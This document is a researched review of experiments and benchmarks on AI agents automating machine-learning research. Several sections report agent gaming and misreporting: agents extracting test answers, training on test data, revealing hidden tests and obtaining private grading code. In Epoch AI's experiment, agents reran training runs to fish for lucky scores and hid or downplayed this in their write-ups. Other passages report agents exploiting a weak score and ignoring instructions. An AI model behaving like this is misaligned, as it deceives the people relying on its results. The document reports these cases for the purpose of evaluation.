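*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* reports 1,197 trials by teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent handled one part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the data, and all could read a shared log of earlier trials, including the failures.

The teams worked on three public tasks. In Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest, the goal is to get the lowest loss from a language model that trains in ten minutes on eight H100s and fits into 16 megabytes, code included. In NanoChat-D12, the goal is to get the highest CORE score from a 12-layer model trained for at most 90 minutes. In CIFAR-10 Airbench96, the goal is to train an image classifier to at least 96% accuracy as fast as possible.

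| Task | Start | End | Change | Trials | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (bits per byte) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12 (CORE, higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 (seconds) | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

The loops kept 3.8% of the changes, close to the 2.9% in Karpathy's large run. Of the other trials, 592 ran properly but improved nothing, and 560 crashed or broke one of the task's limits. On CIFAR-10, 81 of the 97 trials missed the required accuracy.

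Most of the progress came early. In Parameter Golf, the first 200 trials produced 89% of the gain and the next 700 produced the rest. NanoChat-D12 reached 0.2241 by trial 25, and the remaining 175 trials added 0.0003.

The 38.7% gain on NanoChat-D12 reflects flaws in the starting recipe more than the agents' skill. In that recipe, most layers attend only to nearby text, which ran slowly on the researchers' hardware. One agent switched every layer to full attention, for which a faster routine was available. Other agents then used the time saved to train on more text, raising the ratio of training data to model size from 12 to 130. A better attention routine could hardly make training eleven times faster, so the original recipe probably left much of the 90 minutes unused. The final model still scored below GPT-2's 0.2565.

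The final CIFAR-10 recipe averages 96.008% accuracy over ten seeds. This exceeds the 96% threshold by less than one image in 10,000, so another ten seeds could easily average below it. Part of the saving came from skipping accuracy checks used only for the training log.

Failed trials were still useful to the agents. In Parameter Golf, one promising change to the loss made the submission 2,056 bytes too large. Nine trials later, an agent freed enough space elsewhere for the change to fit, and the loop kept it.

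The researchers compared four arrangements on Parameter Golf, with 200 trials each, to find out what the roles and the log contributed. They estimated the number of distinct ideas from the wording of the agents' hypotheses.

| Arrangement | Final score | Changes kept | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared log | 1.0731 | 16 | 135 |
| Ten identical agents with a shared log | 1.0745 | 10 | 41 |
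| One agent | 1.0754 | 14 | 62 |
| Ten specialists without the log | 1.0774 | 3 | 122 |

The specialists gained about a fifth more than the ten identical agents, but each arrangement was run only once, so the difference could be luck. The log seems to have mattered more, because removing it cut the gain by more than half. Without it, the specialists' ideas were almost as varied, but 61.5% of their trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% with the log. The current best program was already close to that limit, and the agents had no way of knowing this. A one-line warning about the limit might have recovered part of the loss.

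The ten specialist agents completed about 18 trials an hour and the single agent about two, so the same 200 trials took roughly 11 hours instead of 88.

### How greedy keeping shaped one agent's hypotheses

Safdar and Saadeldin studied how an acceptance rule affected an agent's ideas over ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours. Their loop kept a change only if it improved the result. It held only one design at a time, so it couldn't return to an earlier design or combine two changes that fail separately but would work together.

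In the later phases, the agent wrote every hypothesis as an extension of the current best design and never went back to a discarded design. It also skipped several directions that its instructions listed, such as training the model to imitate a larger one.

The clearest example comes from the final phase, which used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The loop accepted a compressed form of attention, and the agent's next five proposals were all variations on it, none of which helped. In its notes, the agent repeatedly recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", yet it kept proposing variations. Eighteen hypotheses in this phase raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%.

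Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule and a smaller part to the agent, which retreated to safe proposals after a bold one failed, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. This division is their judgement, since they ran one loop and never varied the rule. They suggest keeping several designs in parallel and reserving one trial in every few for a mechanism the agent hasn't tried.

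The same run shows that changes don't always transfer to a larger model. When the agent moved from a small model that sorted images into 10 classes to one almost four times as large with 100 classes, three of its settings reversed. For example, removing mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images, raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first task, but adding it back raised accuracy by 0.77 points on the second. The data and the model changed together, so it's unclear which caused the reversals. The agent re-examined its old settings only after a person told it to.

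### CT scans and a human supervisor

Autoresearch has also worked outside language modelling. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues, 2026) applied it to computed tomography (CT), which builds an image of the inside of the body from X-ray measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 implemented 26 published methods and tuned each for 20 iterations on two data sets, which took about 1,100 iterations and 134 GPU-hours in total. The score is the share of a standard method's error that the new method removes, so a perfect image scores 1.

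The agent also built a very small method by recombining parts of the others. On breast images, the agent worked alone for 20 iterations, and the score stalled at about 0.50. A person then began suggesting directions it hadn't tried, and the score rose to 0.62 over the next 20. The best full-size method scored 0.89, with about 2,400 times as many parameters. Nobody ran the agent alone for the second 20 iterations, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. But the idea of recombining parts also came from a human, and Maier and colleagues report that the agent invented no new methods and often missed obvious flaws in the images. Most of the human effort went into code that prepares the scanner data.

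Maier and colleagues kept the test images from the agent and scored them once, at the end. They then added mild noise to the X-ray measurements of the same test cases, without retraining any model. The method that had scored 0.89 fell to 0.00, no better than the standard method, while another rose from 0.72 to 0.93. The rankings with and without the noise were almost unrelated (correlation 0.04).

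Retraining the first method on noisy data brought it back up to 0.96, so its design was sound and its training data was the problem. A held-out set can show that a loop has overfitted its examples, but not that the examples differ from the cases the system is meant to handle, because the held-out set differs from those cases in the same way. Real scans are noisy, so the winning method's true error was far higher than the error measured in the loop or on the clean test images.

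### Agents and conventional tuning at equal compute

In a test by Ferreira and colleagues, an agent that could edit all of Karpathy's training code only tied with a conventional tuner that adjusted 14 settings. Their average scores differed by 0.0002, which is negligible next to the standard deviations across seeds (0.0027 for the agent and 0.0019 for the tuner). The comparison slightly favours the agent, because the clock stopped while the language model was running.

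Memory failures explain much of the difference between the methods limited to the 14 settings. Two methods that used a language model to choose settings ran out of GPU memory in 48% and 61% of their trials. Random search ran out in 56%, so the models seem to have learned little from the earlier failures in their prompts. The best conventional tuner ran out in 11%, because it keeps a statistical estimate of which settings work.

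Ferreira and colleagues' best method, the hybrid, did much worse when the language model chose most of the trials. With a mid-sized model choosing half of them, it averaged 0.9746. At 80%, it averaged 0.9902, barely better than the starting code. With a tiny model choosing 10%, it averaged 0.9744, close to its 0.9739 with Opus 4.6. The averages for 10%, 50% and 80% come from only two seeds each.

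A conventional tuner could have found several of the agents' improvements once a person had listed the options. The 14 settings include batch size, depth and the attention pattern, which covers the switch to full attention that began the gain on NanoChat-D12. They do not include the change to where weight decay applies or the change that freed 2,056 bytes.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent called Sara a conventional tuner as a tool. The tuner fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Sara can request suggestions from the tuner, narrow its search range, or overrule it. Every method got the same number of evaluations and was run with ten seeds. The table shows the median gap to the best possible result, so lower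 is better.

| Task | Conventional tuner (Ax) | Language model alone (LLAMBO) | Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid | Sara with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function with 10 settings, no description | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 |
| Neural network settings, Covertype data | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
| Neural network settings, Dionis data | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 |
| Simulated chemical reaction (Buchwald–Hartwig) | 7.43 | 38.78 | 66.87 | 0.34 |

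On the artificial function, where no background knowledge applied, Sara did about as well as Ax. It did better than Ax on tasks with a written description, which let it start in a promising region and then use the surrogate to refine the settings. When Brunzema and colleagues withheld the description, Sara improved about as fast as Ax. The large gap on the chemical reaction may overstate Sara's advantage, since the researchers modelled the simulation on a well-known reaction that a language model will have seen in training.

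The hybrid that won on Karpathy's code did badly here, perhaps because it runs a fixed warm-up before consulting the language model. A method's rank on one task evidently doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. The surrogate needs a fixed list of settings, so the experiment doesn't test free code editing. Equal numbers of evaluations don't mean equal compute, because an agent also uses compute for reasoning.

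On this evidence, an operator who can list the settings that matter should start with a conventional tuner, or give one to the agent. Letting the agent edit the code freely makes more sense once tuning has stopped helping, or when nobody knows which parts of the code to change.

### Failed runs

In published runs, agents have improved real training code, sometimes code that experts had already tuned. These runs don't show how often agents fail, because people seldom publish a run that found nothing. If one run in ten succeeded, and people published every success but only one failure in twenty, 69% of published runs would be successes. The rates of 2.9% and 3.8% for kept changes have the same selection bias, since they come from runs that worked.

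Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* describes an agent that the AI chip company left running overnight to reduce a model's memory use. The agent switched to investigating how few weights the model needed, and by morning it had used 12 hours of compute on that question instead.

METR (2026) classes the nanochat speed-ups as anecdotal evidence that agents can accelerate AI research. It particularly values public leaderboards that record progress on one task over time, because they allow a comparison between agents and people. nanochat's leaderboard allows a rough comparison. Before autoresearch, the time to reach GPT-2 quality fell from 3.04 hours in late January 2026 to 2.02 in early March, a cut of one third in under six weeks. The agent then cut the time by 11% in two days. But the leaderboard doesn't record how many hours people worked on the earlier changes, or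 how many attempts by people or agents never produced an entry.

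## Benchmark tests of agents doing machine learning research

A benchmark reduces the selection bias in published runs because its designers fix the tasks and the budget before any agent starts, and count failures as well as successes. They also usually score the final result on data the agent never sees. Reports on single systems often omit information that readers need to judge them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 67% disclosed how many attempts the researchers made and how they chose which to report, but only 38% released the random seeds or logs that would let others check a run.

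Averaging over many tasks requires a common scale. On one set of research tasks from the company Bespoke Labs, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.67% accuracy on the hardest group of bird images, and 41.28 decibels of image fidelity on a task about faster video generation. Bespoke Labs uses baseline scores for each task to turn such figures into comparable rewards. MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the website Kaggle, allows a comparison with people instead. If a competition had $M$ entries and the agent's program would have finished in place $R$, its percentile rank is

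$$100 \cdot \frac{M - R}{M - 1}$$

so 101st place among 1,001 entries gives 90.

### AIRA2 and its three bottlenecks

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent built mainly at Meta to remove three bottlenecks that had limited earlier agents on MLE-bench.

The first is the number of experiments. An agent that waits for each training run on a single GPU can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on the heavier tasks. AIRA2 runs eight agents at once, each with its own GPU, and none waits for the others. It keeps a population of programs instead of a single best one. When an agent becomes free, AIRA2 picks a program at random, favouring higher-ranked ones, and the agent tries to improve it. The best program has a 45% chance of being picked in a population of ten and about a 6% chance in a population of 100, so the search widens as the population grows. In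 15% of cases the agent combines two programs.

The second bottleneck is unreliable scoring. Earlier agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug could make a bad program look like the best one. AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search. The agents train on 80% of it. A separate program scores their work on another 10%, whose labels they never see, and this score guides the search. The last 10% is used only to choose the final program after the search. The published result is that program's score on the competition's own test set.

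The third is the use of fixed prompts, such as one for drafting a program and another for debugging it, each answered in a single step. AIRA2's agents can instead run code, read the error and try again before submitting.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions with three seeds each, then removed one component at a time. The table shows the average percentile rank after 3, 24 and 72 hours.

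| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Four GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Single-step prompts | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Eight GPUs, every program written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Full system with a newer model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

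Each average has a standard error of about three to four points, so the evidence is strong that reliable scoring and having several GPUs help, but weak that replacing the single-step prompts does. Going from four GPUs to eight made no clear difference after the first few hours.

Reliable scoring mattered more the longer the agents ran. Without it, they made no progress between 24 and 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the agents' own evaluations caused most of the trouble, whereas earlier researchers had blamed such stalls on overfitting. Choosing the final program by its search score worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the untouched 10% of the data. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, the untouched data should have given a much better choice. The version without reliable scoring differs in several ways, so the experiment can't show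 whether hidden labels, fixed data or outside scoring helped most.

The results also qualify the simple model of parallel search, in which trials run side by side achieve less than the same number run in sequence. After 24 GPU-hours, eight agents had reached a score of 59.9 and a single agent 56.8, and by 144 GPU-hours the gap had grown to 7.5 points. The agents have to share their work to gain this advantage. When each program started from scratch, eight GPUs levelled off at about the score that one GPU eventually reached.

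The best competing system, CobraAgent, scored 72.7 after 24 hours on one GPU, nearly nine points below AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1. After three hours on eight GPUs, which is the same 24 GPU-hours, AIRA2 scored 71.7. AIRA2 therefore gets no more out of each GPU-hour than CobraAgent, and leads because it can use more computing power.

### A formula for agents and time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the runs with one, two, four and eight agents:

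$$P(N,t) = 100 \cdot \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \,\log_{10}(\gamma t + 1)\,\log_{10}(\beta N + 1)$$

Here $P$ is the average percentile rank, $N$ the number of agents and $t$ the running time in hours. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much each hour counts, $\beta$ how much each agent counts, and $\alpha$ how quickly the score approaches 100. With the older model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, the fitted values are $\alpha = 0.973$, $\gamma = 2.631$ and $\beta = 4.854$. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithms, but its results can be reproduced with base 10 and not with natural logarithms.

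For eight agents and 24 hours, the two logarithms are $\log_{10}(64.1) = 1.807$ and $\log_{10}(39.8) = 1.600$. Then $g = 0.973 \times 1.807 \times 1.600 = 2.81$, and $P = 100 \times 2.81/3.81 = 73.8$. The measured value was 71.8.

The distance from a perfect score is $100/(g+1)$, which shrinks with the logarithm of time. This is slower than any power law, and therefore slower than every curve in the theory of how fast a loop can lower an error. According to the formula, the same eight agents would take about nine months to halve the distance that remains after 24 hours. This extrapolation is unreliable because no run lasted longer than 72 hours and the formula approaches 100 by construction. The score is also a percentile rank rather than an error. Each further point requires beating more skilled competitors, so the error on the task itself may follow a different curve.

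The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of $C$ GPU-hours between agents and running time. The product of the two logarithms is largest when $\gamma t = \beta N$, which gives $N = \sqrt{\gamma C/\beta}$, rounded to a whole number. For 192 GPU-hours, the best choice is ten agents for 19 hours, with a predicted rank of 73.8. The predicted rank changes little unless the split is extreme. Eight agents for 24 hours come within 0.1 of the best choice, while one agent for 192 hours reaches only 66.9.

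To test whether the formula carries over to another model, the researchers kept $\beta$ and refitted the other two constants to runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro with one and two agents. The refitted formula's predictions for eight agents were typically off by 3.6 points, but the error was much larger early on. After three hours, the formula gives 62, while the agents had already reached 71.7.

### Auditing the record-breaking results

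Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of them. The researchers then reviewed all the code by hand and found problems in five of the 11.

In the worst case, an agent asked to answer questions about financial reports downloaded the original data set from the internet, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. In another case, the agents trained on examples that were in fact the test set. In the remaining three, the agents used existing models that had probably seen the test data or already been trained for nearly the same task.

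The only perfect score among the 11 results was the least legitimate. Five of the six clean results came from models trained from scratch, four to predict properties of molecules and one to predict demand for shared rides. Their errors fell by 8% to 29%, mostly because the agent combined several known methods and averaged their predictions.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, the model found ways to reveal hidden tests and extract expected answers so often that its score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

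### Rediscovering a human invention

AIRA2 mostly recombined known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment meant to require more than that. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new post-training method, meaning a way of further training a language model after it has learned to predict text. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had been trained too early to have seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

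If $B$ is the score of the existing method, the result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent achieved:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - B}{\text{SDPO} - B}$$

Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time the share was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from earlier methods it had access to.

Both agents made their results look better than they were, and an operator who read only their write-ups would have concluded that both had succeeded. They reran nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck, a method that also accounted for most of the cheating in Anthropic's experiment on bad behaviour in small models. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only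 in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both agents also described unhelpful or borrowed mechanisms at length as if they were new.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any agent by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

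The experiment covers only one invention, SDPO, which is a demanding target. SDPO is a published success, and many human projects with a similar budget would also have produced nothing comparable. A fairer human baseline would be researchers who start from the same existing method and don't know SDPO either.

### Other tests on training recipes

Results from the second half of 2026 consistently show that agents are good at improving a given recipe but seldom go beyond known methods. Prime Intellect repeated its contest in fast language-model training with newer models and cut off their internet access because agents had earlier relied too much on other people's published changes. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. But the best recipes all used techniques similar to those in the existing literature,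 and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

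Two other benchmarks differ mainly in how much computing power they allow. In Epoch AI's listing of *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets a small model not trained for chat, one H100 GPU and ten hours, with no starting code, and has to improve the model by any method it likes. The score is averaged over four models and seven tests, which makes it harder to succeed with a trick that suits only one of them. The OpenRSI Index, still a preview, is planned to include tasks of up to 20,864 GPU-hours per run, in which agents try to improve on the human recipe they start from. That maximum is about 2,000 times the budget of PostTrainBench, and mistakes at this scale use too much computing time for an agent to rely on trying hundreds of changes.

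### Questions without a score

All these tests give the agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test without one. It used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write a paper on each. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

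The agents did almost all of the engineering on their own. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem that needed a person was a bug in the software that ran the agent. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

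The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the human authors' but dismissed them after small, weak experiments. In the persona study, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal exists, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

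Criticism didn't help the agents much. They could ask a second AI agent to review their drafts, and over about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised most of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, mixed with many minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed better experiments. They did not hide bad results, and they gave up their more attractive claims as soon as the evidence went against them, in marked contrast to the write-ups in Epoch AI's test.

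Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew an AI had written the papers and had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. But some of the faults leave little room for bias, such as both papers exceeding the conference's page limit despite explicit instructions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the failures recurred.

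### Judging papers with and without their code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a larger sample by relying mostly on automated review. Three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, averaged 5.42 on the same scale.

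Three AI reviewers with access to the code and logs gave lower scores. People then checked every paper against its files.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with code and logs | Papers whose results didn't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

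Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared once the reviewers could see the files. The two kinds of review also used different models and instructions, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. The human check is stronger evidence because whether a number in a paper matches the output file is a matter of fact. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

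The manuscript reviewer was also poor at telling good papers written by people from bad ones. It favoured 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. If a loop accepted helpful and harmful changes at those rates, and gains and harms were equal in size, about 41% of proposals would need to be helpful for the loop to make progress. Part of the disagreement between the reviewer and ICLR comes from inconsistency in conference decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

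One possible remedy is to check the code automatically. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a program that looks for the code behind the claims in an agent's paper and runs it. This can catch invented results, but a badly chosen experiment passes if the paper describes it correctly.

### Fast feedback, task length and prior knowledge

A common explanation for this pattern is that agents do well when feedback is fast and exact, and badly when they have to come up with the question or the measure themselves. The contrast between AIRA2's competitions and the two rejected papers fits this explanation. So does a test in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows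 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Meanwhile, the models continued to improve rapidly on tasks that a program can check.

Epoch AI's experiment is the main evidence against the simple form of this explanation. The agents had a clearly defined score and still failed to find a good method. Their feedback was slower and noisier than in a five-minute loop, which may explain some of the failure. But a clear score evidently isn't enough when progress requires a new method.

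The length of the run explains only part of the agents' failures. AIRA2 kept improving for 72 hours, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made their worst decisions within the first day, when they still had most of their time and money. Length probably contributed to other failures, such as forgetting the page limit. The time the work takes people may also matter, because the two papers had taken their human authors months, and agents tend to do worse on tasks that take people longer.

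Prior knowledge is the stronger rival explanation. Winning solutions to many Kaggle competitions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search may just give the model more chances to recall one. In Epoch AI's test, the best-performing model apparently remembered the answer. Problems with an exact score also tend to have a large literature, so the effect of the score is hard to separate from that of prior knowledge. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation either, since Fable 5 fell short even though it had the SDPO paper, and the agents that wrote the rejected papers started with reasonable hypotheses but lacked the judgement to test them properly.

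Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, both of which now have successors. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

A direct test would keep the question and time limit fixed and change only the feedback. The study on unfamiliar tabular data would suit this well, because a detector can naturally be scored by the share of such data it catches at a given rate of false alarms. One group of agents could get that score within minutes for every design, while another would have to devise its own experiments. If both groups gave up on their first hypotheses equally early, the lack of a score would not be the reason.

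## What companies report from daily use

Companies can watch agents do work that their own staff would otherwise do, with the crashes, costs and conflicting goals that benchmarks tend to leave out. Amazon has published a detailed account of two keep-if-better loops in this setting, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published broader figures on how much of their research is now done by agents.

### Twelve weeks of book recommendations at Amazon

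*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project that ran two loops in the part of Amazon that recommends books. One loop improved a model that gives each book an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, so that books likely to interest the same customer end up close together. The other improved a model that sorts books into groups and subgroups.

| | Embedding loop | Grouping loop |
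|---|---|---|
| What the agent could change | The whole training script | Settings and the model's architecture |
| Time per trial | 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs | 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU |
| Cost per trial | Hundreds of dollars | About 760 times less |
| Trials | More than 60, in 6 runs | More than 150, in 15 runs |
| Score of the hand-tuned model | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best score | 6.90% | 0.735 |

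The evaluator scores the embeddings by taking a book that a customer bought, finding the six closest books, and checking whether the customer's next purchase is among them. Four engineer-weeks of manual work had brought the success rate to 3.79%. The loop reached 6.90%, which is 1.82 times as high, but the share of purchases the model missed fell only from 96.2% to 93.1%. The lowest achievable miss rate is probably high, since nobody can predict most purchases with six guesses, so the loop may have removed a much larger share of the avoidable error than of the total.

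The 6.90% is also the best result from the 11 dates on which the team evaluated the final model. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned figure. If the hand-tuned figure is typical of the old model, the true gain is about 2.4 percentage points, 0.7 points less than the headline gain.

The grouping score measures how similar the books within a group are, and random groups score 0.26. The agent raised it from 0.348 to 0.691 in its first phase, which is 89% of the total gain. The rest came after a person told the agent to combine data on customer behaviour with data on the books' content.

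Chandran and colleagues calculated both scores from past data. They had no live results when they published, because trials with real customers were still under way. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop on two ranking models, where gains on past data did not reliably carry over to live use. The score had put too much weight on cases where the user was navigating to a known destination, which are easy to predict.

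The Amazon paper doesn't report how many changes the loops kept. It classes about 65% of the grouping trials as productive, but that includes trials that ruled something out, so it isn't a keep rate. The first version in *MLE Agents* kept 10 of 64 changes on one model and 5 of 43 on the other. A redesigned version kept 325 of 1,097, or 30%, about ten times the rate in Karpathy's large run. But the redesign also changed the score and the search budget, and a keep rate can rise because the acceptance rule is lenient rather than because the ideas are good.

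The keep rate also depends on which experiments are counted. *AutoLR* (2026), an audit of another recommendation loop, found 3,289 distinct experiments in the records, of which only 1,586 were completed evaluations of a change. Dividing the same number of kept changes by the smaller total would roughly double the rate.

### What went wrong at Amazon

The 458 trials in the earlier geometric example would take six months to a year at 9 to 19 hours each. Failed trials can therefore waste a lot of time, and 18% of the embedding trials failed for technical reasons such as running out of memory. In one run of the grouping loop, the evaluator timed out on eleven trials in a row before a person intervened.

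For the embedding loop, the team added a second agent that corrects each script before it runs. In its first use, it fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left an eight-GPU job running on one GPU for more than ten hours. The grouping loop has no second agent and restores the old version after a failure. The difference in cost justifies this. If 18% of trials fail, preventing every failure is worth $90 per trial when a trial costs $500, but only 12 cents when it costs 760 times less.

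Memory was a persistent problem. The team kept instructions and findings in a file that was passed to every new run. For the grouping loop, this file stated that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) makes the model overfit, and it instructed the agent not to try that again. The agent tried it at least six times, usually reasoning that circumstances had changed. A line of code that rejected any such run would have been more reliable than the written instruction. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes a more structured memory for similar work, in which a playbook for each model records working commands, recurring failures and dead ends. Its developers report that execution became more reliable as the playbooks grew.

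Both loops also stalled. In the embedding loop, a third agent, the critic, steps in when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five trials. Its most useful message was that the problem lay in the input data, not the model. The first agent then described each book by the books that people buy alongside it, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three trials.

| Stage of the embedding project | Best score |
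|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 3.79% |
| Agent changes settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent rewrites the whole script | 4.17% |
| With an agent that corrects scripts | 5.48% |
| With the critic as well | 6.90% |

These stages ran one after another, so the table can't separate the effect of each new agent from the effect of more time, as Chandran and colleagues acknowledge. But the first two agent stages fit the argument that editing code freely matters most once tuning has stopped helping.

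The grouping agent found it could raise its score by allowing many more codes, which produced ever smaller groups. At the deeper levels, many groups contained a single book, which made the hierarchy useless. The agent couldn't edit the evaluator in either loop, but it could exploit a weakness in the score itself. The team added a limit and further measures of usefulness, and no run met all three targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflict, which is plausible, although 150 failed trials by one kind of agent don't prove it. A person eventually handled the conflict with a processing step outside the model, where the agent couldn't make changes.

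OpenAI reported that some of its agents obtained private grading code in July 2026, so a fixed evaluator also has to be inaccessible to the agents.

The agent's most surprising contribution was wider coverage of the catalogue, which didn't improve its score. The hand-tuned model covered only about 17% of the books because it needed records of books bought together. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, gave the remaining books embeddings based on their text, which raised coverage to 98%. Chandran and colleagues note that coverage and the purchase score trade off against each other, so a strict keep-if-better rule could easily have rejected the change.

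They estimate that the loops saved about eight engineer-weeks. This is probably too high, because it counts the engineering equivalent of failed trials and repeated tests as time saved, when that work should count against the agent. At several hundred dollars per trial, the embedding loop alone probably used tens of thousands of dollars of computing.

### How OpenAI counts successful tasks

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers a much wider range of work than a single loop and includes estimates of how often coding agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from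 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

According to OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI system (an "agentic classifier") judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the true outcome and left out uncertain cases. The November comparison uses an updated method, so some details may differ.

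Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 30 have unclear outcomes, and 32 of the other 70 succeed. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If 10% of tasks were monitoring and 90% were code for running models, the two success rates above would average 30%. With 40% monitoring, they would average 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either task. OpenAI recorded a notable increase in monitoring work between January and August, and it cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they now delegate harder work, that change could also hide an improvement.

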